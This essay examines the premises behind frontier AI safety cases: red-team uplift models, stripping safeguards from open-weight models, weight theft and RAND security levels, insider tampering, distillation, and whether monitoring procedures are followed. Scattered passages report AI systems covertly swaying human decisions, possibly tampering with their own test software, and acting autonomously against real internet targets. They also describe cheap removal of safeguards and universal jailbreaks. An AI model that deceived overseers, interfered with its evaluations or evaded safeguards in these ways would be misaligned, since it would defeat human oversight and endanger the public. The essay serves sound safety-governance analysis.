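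This test of the premise was direct and demanding, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods at the time. However, it covered only two kinds of harm and measured what OpenAI could get out of the model in August 2025. The weights are still available, so people can combine them with later training methods and tools. A developer that hosts its model can test it again and withdraw it if necessary. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight.

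### How the misuse sketch calculates risk

If a model can cause serious harm, the developer has to rely on safeguards and show that they deter enough people. In the misuse sketch, Clymer and colleagues turn red-team results into an estimate of yearly harm. The calculation combines the effort it takes to get around the safeguards, the time it takes to cause the harm, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

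Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Each member of the red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil as many as possible, in any order. Graders score the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each person's results produce an effort curve, which relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

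Account bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers' work, so instead of banning them, the developer just tells them when it would have done so. A separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer uses that team's results to decide how much time to add for each ban.

Next come the time-cost curves, which relate the time a novice spends on an attempt to the probability that it succeeds. Call this probability N(t) with no assistant, B(t) with a bare assistant that has no safeguards, and S(t) with the safeguarded assistant. Experts estimate the first two, partly from capability tests. The developer works out the third from the effort curves. If a novice with the bare assistant makes Q requests a week, k requests take k/Q weeks. Safeguards add a delay of E(k) weeks, so

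S(k/Q + E(k)) = B(k/Q).

The novice gets just as far as before, but later. The delay reduces risk only because people give up, so the calculation also needs a willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), which describes how long novices will persist. With *a* attempts a year and average damage *D* from each success:

Risk without the assistant = a × D × ∫ N(t) f(t) dt

Risk with the safeguarded assistant = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

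Uplift is the second figure minus the first.

The paper's second equation, for the risk without the assistant, has a misprint. It uses the curve for the bare assistant instead of the curve for no assistant. Clymer and colleagues define the no-assistant curve just above, and it is clear from their text that they meant to use it. Safeguards only add delay, so S(t) can never exceed B(t). The printed formula could therefore never give an uplift above zero, and every assistant would pass.

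Some invented figures show how the corrected version works. Suppose that there are 20 attempts a year, that novices persist for ten weeks on average, and that a success causes $1 billion of damage. Each week of effort adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success with no assistant, and 0.05 points with the bare assistant. The yearly risk is then $20 million without the assistant and $100 million with the bare one. If evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, progress halves and the risk is $50 million. The uplift is $30 million, compared with $80 million if there were no safeguards. (The misprinted formula would give minus $50 million.)

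If someone removes the safeguards in the example, E(k) falls to zero, S(t) becomes equal to B(t), and the uplift rises from $30 million to $80 million. Fine-tuning could raise it further by making the bare assistant better at the harmful task.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false but a developer can make all of them conservative. Two look especially vulnerable to changes after deployment. One is that novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more. That fits a person who reads an answer and then does practical work, but not someone whose agent works unattended overnight. The other is that the number of attempts each year stays fixed. If new tools make an attempt less laborious, more people may try.

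### One month to respond

The red team cannot find every jailbreak before release, and a much larger group of users will look for them and share them afterward. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing during deployment. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They call the one-month limit arbitrary.

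To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, they simulate novices starting attempts at random times, followed by a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because an attempt takes time even with full help. In their example, it passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, which seems to leave plenty of time to respond.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's one month under the main claim starts when it identifies the rising risk. The developer therefore has about two months to notice the problem. A footnote instead includes the time taken to notice the problem in the one month, which makes the commitment harder to meet.

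The three-month figure also depends on example parameters. Clymer and colleagues assume, for instance, that a published jailbreak does not affect how often people make attempts. If publicity drew in more novices, the risk would reach the threshold sooner. Even a generous margin is useful only if the developer acts on the warning, which is a premise about the company.

Clymer and colleagues restrict their sketch to slow attempts by novices with under $30,000, but their top-level claim covers a whole class of risks. They therefore also need to claim that the assistant cannot raise the risk above the threshold in any other way, which they support with expert assessment of capability tests. If the experts overlook a way for the assistant to help a well-funded group, the conclusion fails however good the red-team results are.

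Fast attacks are a harder problem. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats to future work. This leaves out many threats in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated network took less than a day. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by an AI research group, includes another example from October 2026, in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each. Nobody could have restricted access to GLM-5.3 in response, because anyone can download it.

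### How well safeguards survive modification

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the misuse sketch that remains in a copy of the weights, whether the developer released the copy or someone stole it. The safety case for an open model can rely only on safeguards that persist in the weights.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that modifying an open model can undo its safeguards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open models, including five with extra protection against tampering. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Modified models also had to keep at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is less dangerous. Every model scored above 0.74 after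 at least one of the modifications.

The models in that comparison were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues ran further tests on models with 32 and 70 billion. The score measures willingness to answer, not the ability to help someone cause a catastrophe. AISI has tested much more capable open models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in summer 2026, reports that safeguards barely impeded cyber evaluations of two leading models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

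Removing an open model's safeguards is also cheap. Casper, a co-author of *TamperBench*, puts the cost at hundreds of dollars, or a few thousand at most. That is well within the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, who could also download one of the many modified models online.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues found that the current methods, which build resistance into the model before release, largely failed under systematic testing. They also cite a review that compared the inventors' claims for such defences with outside tests. The inventors often reported that a defence withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but outside teams found that the best withstood several hundred. A safety case that relied on the inventors' figures could overstate the effort an attacker needs by more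 than a factor of ten.

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that safety doesn't depend on refusals that someone could remove. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for its open models. This turns the safeguards argument back into an inability argument, so the developer has to test whether someone could teach the model the missing material. Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well such filtering works, partly because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses. They describe attempts to erase knowledge after training as fragile.

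Closed models are in a better position, but their safeguards can also weaken if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which training on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. The 2024 paper by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues uses the premise that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service, but a customer could obey every term and still end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests. The developer can screen the training data, although researchers have gotten harmful training past such screening. It can also test each customer's version before allowing its use, which would be better evidence than a promise from the customer.

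Casper is more optimistic about closed models that people use as supplied. He says a developer can make such a model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly secure, by combining careful training with monitoring of users and conversations. If he is right, the approach in the misuse sketch can work for a well-guarded model on the developer's own servers, but it cannot control the supply of other models.

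### Open models and the case for a closed one

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

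The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months before. AISI had estimated from its own tests that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train towards questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now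 just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by Mozilla, reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips and that models that fit on a single chip are considerably weaker. Many novices would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could add its own safeguards.

Even so, a gap of several months is short compared with the life of many safety cases. Balesni and colleagues, for example, wrote theirs for a one-year deployment. If an open model caught up after three months, then for the other nine months a closed model's safeguards would block abilities that people could get elsewhere. With a gap of six to seven months, this would last five or six months.

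The release of an open model can make a closed developer's uplift-based safety case easier to make while increasing total risk. In the invented example, suppose that someone releases an open model as capable as the bare assistant. Novices can now get that help whatever the closed developer does, so the risk without the closed assistant rises from $20 million to $100 million a year. Total risk doubles from $50 million to $100 million, but the closed assistant's uplift drops from $30 million to zero because nobody gains by struggling with its safeguards.

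The calculation is correct, since the closed assistant adds nothing at that point, but "no uplift" does not mean that the danger is under control. Developers should state in a safety case whether the threshold applies to one model's contribution or to the total risk. A single developer can argue about its own model's contribution, but the total risk depends on what every other developer releases.

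Open models can also help people get around a closed model's safeguards. Clymer and colleagues let their red team use other AI models, as a real attacker would. Those models improve every few months, so red-team results from the start of a deployment may overstate how long the safeguards would delay an attacker at the end of it. This is another reason for the continued testing Clymer and colleagues propose.

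Safeguards on a closed model still serve a purpose. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. On this view, the safeguards delay a given kind of misuse by some months, and a safety case could state what defenders need to finish in that time.

Developers of open models can also defend a release by comparing the model with those already available. Besides testing modified versions of its model, OpenAI asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It concluded that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the modified version. Wallace and colleagues say that the release might increase those capabilities marginally. If each developer compares its model only with those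 already available, marginal increases over a long series of releases can add up to a large one that no single safety case has to justify.

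## Theft of model weights and threats from insiders

Most safeguards work only on the copies of a model that the developer runs itself. A developer that relies on them therefore also assumes that nobody obtains the weights without permission, whether by breaking in or by abusing authorised access. In a report on protecting weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

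The misuse sketch relies on this premise when it claims that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues support the claim with the developer's policies on testing and response, and with the remark that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. None of these policies covers the security of the weights, so the remark about outsiders is the only support for that part of the claim.

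A theft of the model's weights would leave the developer worse off than the universal jailbreak in the sketch's simulation. The developer can respond to the jailbreak by restricting access before the risk passes the threshold, but restricting its own service would not stop a thief from running the stolen copy.

### Which arguments survive a theft

RAND explains that someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, to use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Classifiers, identity checks and account bans run on the developer's servers, so a safety argument that relies on them fails once the weights are stolen. A control argument also fails, because the monitoring is part of the developer's system. So does an argument that the model can be trusted to behave well, because a thief can retrain the model.

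Some developers acknowledge this dependence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, quotes the coding company Magic as saying that its safeguards are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession".

A sound inability argument still holds if the model's weights are stolen, because it already covers that situation. Clymer and colleagues (2024) require the developer to show that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and their red team plans as though the weights were public.

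A thief can keep a copy of the model after the safety case's deployment window has ended and improve it with methods and tools developed later. An inability argument therefore needs a margin for progress beyond the window, or it depends on the weights staying secure.

### Adding theft to the uplift model

The uplift model for misuse has no term for theft, but adding one is simple. Let q be the probability that someone steals the weights and that novices can then use the model without safeguards. The expected risk is

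Risk = (1 − q) × R(with safeguards) + q × R(without safeguards)

Suppose the yearly risk is 1 unit with safeguards and 20 units without them, and q is 5%. The total is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 units, nearly double what the developer would report if it ignored theft. Uplift increases by a larger factor, because the risk that would exist without the assistant is subtracted from both figures. If that risk is 0.5 units, uplift almost triples, from 0.5 to 1.45 units.

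In this example, halving either the risk with safeguards or the probability of theft reduces the total to 1.475. The effects are equal because q happens to match the ratio of the two risks, 1 to 20. If q is above that ratio, cutting the probability of theft by a given percentage reduces the total more than cutting the risk with safeguards by the same percentage. Better safeguards lower the ratio, so the formula suggests that security matters most for developers with the most effective safeguards.

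The calculation assumes the theft happens on the first day of the year. A later theft would do less harm that year, but the harm could continue in the following years, which a one-year estimate leaves out. By then, the developer may have withdrawn its own copies.

A bigger problem is that R(without safeguards) measures the risk from novices, while the thief is more likely to be a state or a criminal group, which might never give novices access to the model. Suppose that 4 of the 5 percentage points represent a state that keeps its copy secret, and the other 1 a group that posts the weights online. Novices get the model without safeguards only in the second case, so the risk from them is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 units.

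But the state presumably had a reason for stealing the model. The misuse sketch's novices have less than $30,000 each, and its calculation doesn't estimate what a state would do. If the state's use of the model would cause 19 units of harm on average, the total is again 1.95, and if it would cause 200, the total is 9.19. A developer would need a separate estimate for each kind of thief, and the estimate for states would probably rest mostly on judgement.

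### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for how well a developer protects its weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways attackers could obtain model weights, sorted attackers into five categories of increasing capability, and defined a security level (SL) for each category.

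| Level | Attackers that the system should probably stop | Examples of testing that RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who do not choose a target | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Mandatory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Continuous penetration tests, and an elite outside team that also tests insider threats |
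| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Attempts to extract the weights, both by hand and automatically |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | An active search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A well-defended network is little help if a forgotten copy of the weights is stored somewhere less secure. A security argument therefore has to cover every route to the weights, much as the side-claim in Bloomfield and Rushby's example has to cover every threat to a test.

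The scale is least certain at its highest levels. Some of RAND's experts thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of requirements for AI datacentres at that level.

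A security level indicates which attackers a system can probably stop, but the uplift calculation requires a probability, q. RAND's experts scored how feasible each method would be for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, ten independent attempts with a 0.5% chance each give a combined chance of about 4.9%. A developer that meets SL3 still has to estimate how many attackers more capable than those SL3 is meant to stop will try to steal the weights.

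### What developers say about their security

Developers publish more about the security they recommend than about the security they have. Companies' security levels are not public, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a personal estimate of them. The speaker says weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That would fall short of SL2, where weights are kept only on servers.

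Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which it first activated in May 2025. It recommends that the industry adopt stronger security, roughly in line with SL4, once a model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

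The change dates from February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that some protections for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and gives RAND's judgement about SL5 as an example. This is a reasonable account of how hard the problem is, but a safety case needs the weights to actually be secure, and the difficulty of securing them is a reason to estimate q higher.

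The recommendation also seems to fall one level short of its goal. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that theft will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, even groups backed by the most capable states. RAND's SL4 covers most standard operations by such states, but only SL5 covers their top-priority operations. A model that could do the work of a whole AI research staff might well be a top priority. Anthropic adds that developers should prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, which could require more than SL4.

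In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post on the February version of the policy, Zvi welcomes the references to SL4 and insiders but argues that the policy makes no real commitments. Zvi reasons that if the recommendations describe what would keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own standard. Anthropic would presumably reply that its security alone could not make the industry safe. That is true of total risk, but a safety case for one model still requires that model's weights to be secure.

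Google DeepMind's framework uses security levels in line with RAND's. According to METR's comparison from December 2025, Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that automate it, provided that the whole field adopts SL4. RAND says that SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks at that level. A developer could therefore meet the recommended level for a model that gives real help with weapons without protecting the model's weights from a dishonest employee.

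METR found that 11 of the 12 published company policies dealt with weight security, so developers have considered the premise even though the safety case sketches include no argument for it. Some of Anthropic's reports on actual models do include weight security in their safety arguments. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed it among its measures against chemical and biological misuse, alongside classifiers and access controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the next report, mentions defences against distillation and an appendix on weight security.

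A report with a section on security may still not cover theft by people. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's security controls but limits its scope to harm caused largely by the model's own actions, which excludes threats that involve deliberate harm by humans. The controls may well stop those threats too, but the report's conclusion does not cover them.

### Insiders

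Insider threats come from people who use their authorised access to steal, leak or tamper. Many defences against outsiders do little to stop insiders, who are already past them. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that countering them deserves significant effort.

An insider can undermine a safety case by stealing the weights, which has the same effect as theft by an outsider. An insider can also remove safeguards without taking the weights, by switching off a classifier or exempting some accounts from it. Insiders who tamper with training could give the model a hidden behaviour that tests are unlikely to reveal, and the developer's evidence would then no longer apply to the model in use.

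Tampering can also defeat an inability argument, which theft alone cannot do if the argument is sound. The developer believes that the model lacks a dangerous ability because tests did not find it. If an insider altered the test results, or trained the model further after the tests, the developer would have no basis for that belief.

In the misuse sketch, Clymer and colleagues briefly consider tampering with training data but dismiss it because nobody in a position to do this is plausibly motivated to help novices develop pathogens. That may be right for the threat they examine. The same reasoning would not help in a safety case about sabotage or cyberattacks, where an insider could want to plant hidden behaviour in the model for personal use or on behalf of a government.

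RAND's levels do not cover this kind of tampering either. They concern the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and RAND says that protecting a model's integrity is important but outside its scope. A developer that reached SL4 would have good evidence that its weights were hard to steal, but it would need a further argument that nobody had secretly altered the model or its safeguards.

To prevent theft by insiders, RAND recommends that developers give fewer people access to the weights and have the rest work through software that makes copying difficult. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access drops to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting for investors and others with influence.

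Anthropic has narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security standard covers. Its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists plans from October 2024 that include requiring several people to authorise access to weights and having outside testers simulate insider attacks. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state from the standard. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Ordinary employees remained in scope, but the staff who could most easily take the weights or cover up a theft are likely to count as sophisticated.

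The July 2026 policy is far more ambitious on paper. In it, Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by human insiders and AI systems.

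Including the chief executive creates a problem for the review of the case, because under the same policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing it, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. An argument that senior staff cannot misuse the model would be more convincing if someone outside their control made the final decision on it.

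Some people also have permission to use a model outside its normal safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. In July 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models with safeguards removed and with internet access. According to ai.rud.is, models acted autonomously against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. Neither case involved a malicious insider, but both show that risk estimates that assume safeguards do not cover everyone who can use the model.

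### What a security case could offer as evidence

A developer could support the premise with access records, audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Each supports a different claim. Access records show who has used the weights and how many people could have. Audits show whether the controls described in a policy exist and work. A penetration test can show that a team with a certain budget, level of skill and amount of time did not get in.

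Penetration tests give weak support for a low value of q. If testers make 20 independent attempts and all of them fail, this rules out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 14% per attempt. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above the 2.5 in a million discussed in connection with Buhl and colleagues' miniature sketch would take more than a million. Real attackers may also be more capable than the testers. Test results can therefore support an argument about the system's design but cannot replace it.

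The absence of any known theft is even weaker evidence. RAND notes that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of its national security experts said that most attacks by well-resourced states never become public. Records can also be incomplete or altered, especially by an insider who manages them. RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs in hardware at SL4, which would make such tampering harder.

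Much of this evidence has to stay confidential, because describing the defences in detail would help an attacker. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly share everything about their security. At SL4, it calls for them to classify details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, so the public sees less of the evidence for models that need more protection.

Independent reviewers can partly solve this. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive risk reports with only legally necessary redactions and publish their own assessment, including whether the hidden material affects any disagreement they have with the company. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy requires this review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.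 The reviewers must also be experts in testing AI for dangerous capabilities, and that expertise differs from knowing whether a datacentre can withstand a foreign intelligence agency. Anthropic may split a report among reviewers by expertise, so it could give the security sections to a specialist.

A reviewer of a safety case could keep the security details secret and still publish conclusions about which attackers the weights are secure against, whether those include insiders, and until what date. Readers could then compare these attackers with the ones that the rest of the case assumes.

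### Distillation

A competitor can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. When someone else distills a model without permission, the resulting model may have many of the original's abilities but none of the safeguards around it.

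In 2024, RAND listed distillation among the threats to model weights, but its experts agreed that they were very unsure how feasible such AI-specific methods were. RAND considered this uncertainty itself a serious concern for anyone who wants assurance that a model is secure, and called for more research.

A safety case that relies on secure weights should therefore state whether distillation is in scope. Even SL5 security for the weights would not prevent it, because a distiller can collect outputs through ordinary accounts. The defences are closer to those against misuse, such as the limits RAND suggests on how much one set of credentials can use the model. The harm is also harder to estimate than after a theft, because the copy may be weaker than the original, and an inability argument for the original does not automatically cover a new model that combines the original's outputs with other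 training.

Distillation can also distort an uplift calculation. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without its assistant, which includes the risk from other companies' models. If one of those models learned a dangerous ability from the assistant's outputs, the developer would be subtracting a risk it helped create. The assistant would seem to add less risk as more of its abilities spread to other models. To avoid this, the developer could estimate the risk in a world where its assistant had never been available.

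Knowledge of how to build a model can spread too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to techniques and design know-how, which are held in code, documents and people's memories. Some can be passed on in a short conversation. Even if the weights were secure, a departing employee could help a rival build a similar model, though the rival would still need the data and computing power to train it.

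## Whether the developer follows its own safety procedures

A developer can keep its model weights secure and still fail to run the safeguards it has described, even without bad faith or tampering. An engineer might forget to connect a new tool to the monitoring system, or alerts might go unread over a holiday weekend. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore assumes that the developer runs the monitoring everywhere it said it would, reads the alerts, and responds as promised and on time.

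These conditions form a chain. Let c be the share of harmful activity that the monitoring covers, d the share of covered activity that it flags, r the share of flags that someone reads and understands, and t the share of those cases in which the developer responds before the harm occurs. Then

Share of harmful activity stopped = c × d × r × t

If each of the four factors is 90%, the developer stops about 66% of harmful activity and misses 34%. A developer that tested only how well its monitor recognises harmful activity would report missing 10%. Even with a perfect monitor, the other three factors would still let 27% through. Those factors depend on how the company works, and tests of the model do not measure them.

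Company-wide averages can also overstate how much harmful activity is monitored, because the riskiest work may happen in the newest tools, and those may be the last to be monitored.

### Policies in place of evidence

In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks depends on the developer's procedures. Nobody can test for a kind of attack that hasn't been thought of, so the evidence for this claim concerns what the developer will do after release. The developer monitors the system, what people build with it, and the wider threat landscape, with help from government agencies and groups that share intelligence about attacks. If something new appears, staff follow the template's protocols for revising the safety case or taking the system offline.

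These protocols specify who may withdraw the model, but not whether that person has ever practised doing so or would answer a call outside working hours. Goemans and colleagues also record the defeater that a novel attack might cause harm before the developer can notice and respond. Records showing that staff always follow the protocol would not rule this out, because the protocol itself may be too slow.

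The template sets a higher standard for evidence about testing. Goemans and colleagues suggest an independent review of the testers' report and of transcripts from individual runs to show that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. They also suggest governance audits of the developer's quality management. A developer could offer the same kinds of evidence about its monitoring and emergency response.

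The misuse sketch also relies on the developer's policies as evidence that it will maintain the safeguards, keep testing them and respond to rising risk within a month. If the testing lapses, the developer may never learn that the risk has risen, and the month for responding would then never start. The red team's results would no longer apply to the assistant people are using if the safeguards lapsed.

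The invented figures from the earlier misuse sketch show the possible effect. The assistant added $30 million of risk a year with safeguards and $80 million without them. Suppose the safeguards stopped working on one route to the assistant, with no change to the developer's written policy. If a fifth of the novices used that route, the added risk would be $40 million a year. If word got around and all of them used it, the added risk would be $80 million.

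Policies can't show what staff actually do, but they still give an auditor something to compare it with.

### Why tests of the model are not enough

In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. In one, they argue that product assurance, meaning evidence about the model itself, is not enough to justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm, and that the developer also needs assurance about its processes and organisation. They note that aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and medical devices never treat product tests as sufficient.

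They describe four ways in which a case built only on product tests can fail:

- **Configuration management.** Developers update models between major releases. Without controls on changes and repeated testing, results for one version do not carry over to the next.
- **Integrity of the tests.** The testing software might be faulty. A model in use inside the company might also be able to interfere with it, since the software is code like any other.
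- **Governance.** Test scores do not show that a company will maintain its oversight when doing so becomes expensive. Someone needs defined authority to escalate a concern or veto a release.
- **Culture and competence.** Staff need the right skills, and they need to be able to report mistakes without blame. Google DeepMind had said that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt", which Barrett and colleagues think a competence process should have caught before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

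Barrett and colleagues say that any one of these is enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. Their claim is most convincing for configuration management, because an uncontrolled change means the evidence was gathered on a different system from the one in use. It is less convincing for a poor safety culture, which gives a reviewer reason to doubt all of the developer's evidence but doesn't prevent the developer from running a sound test.

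In another counter-case, Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents against Google DeepMind's claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They argue that the important factors in both incidents were access to a privileged route for making changes and the failure of ordinary controls. The CrowdStrike incident also illustrates the point about configuration management, because customers were already running a validated product when the faulty update arrived.

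Barrett and colleagues also mention a deliberate breach at the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader built up huge unauthorised positions. The loss was well above the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The trader hid what he was doing, which fits Google DeepMind's view that stealth matters. But he was junior, and the bank's controls failed to stop him for a long time, so causing severe harm may require much less stealth than the most skilled humans can manage.

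Even if ordinary oversight worked well for people, a developer would have to show that it also works for AI. Barrett and colleagues point out that AI systems act faster than people and produce more output than anyone can read. Many copies share the same weights, so they may all make the same mistake. Human overseers also tire of alerts and come to trust the system too much. In one Google DeepMind test, models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

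The people who oversee AI systems may also depend on them. If AI writes the code for monitors and logs, a flaw in that AI can weaken the checks on later models. Barrett and colleagues want a developer to specify who reviews the AI's work, who can approve it, how fast someone can intervene, how concerns reach senior staff, and how to shut the system down. Google DeepMind's published safety case did not specify any of these.

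### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can fail because of the organisations responsible for it, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod shows. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up most of the safety case for this type of aircraft over the preceding years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft accepted the work, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not challenge it properly. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so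 they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The Nimrod safety case had an author, a customer and an independent adviser, much like the arrangements people now propose for frontier AI. It failed because none of them did the job the procedure assigned to them. An open hazard, like an unread alert, is a possible danger that the system has recorded but nobody has dealt with. Treating the Nimrod's long service record as evidence of safety also resembles an argument AI developers might make, that a model must be safe because nothing terrible has happened yet.

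The comparison is limited because much of the failure was in preparing the Nimrod safety case, whereas the premise here mostly concerns what happens after a developer has written one. A single disaster also cannot show how often organisations fail in this way.

### Monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic goes further than any of the sketches in arguing that its procedures work. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims, in the part on misalignment, about the models and the measures around them. It claims, for example, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that the measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, it claims only that the measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm.

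An appendix describes the monitoring. Some of it is asynchronous, meaning that automated systems examine activity after it happens. Other measures, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and reviews of code changes, can block an action beforehand. The difference matters for t in the chain above because checking afterwards can help with harm that builds slowly or that staff can reverse, but comes too late for harm that is immediate and permanent. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately.

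METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

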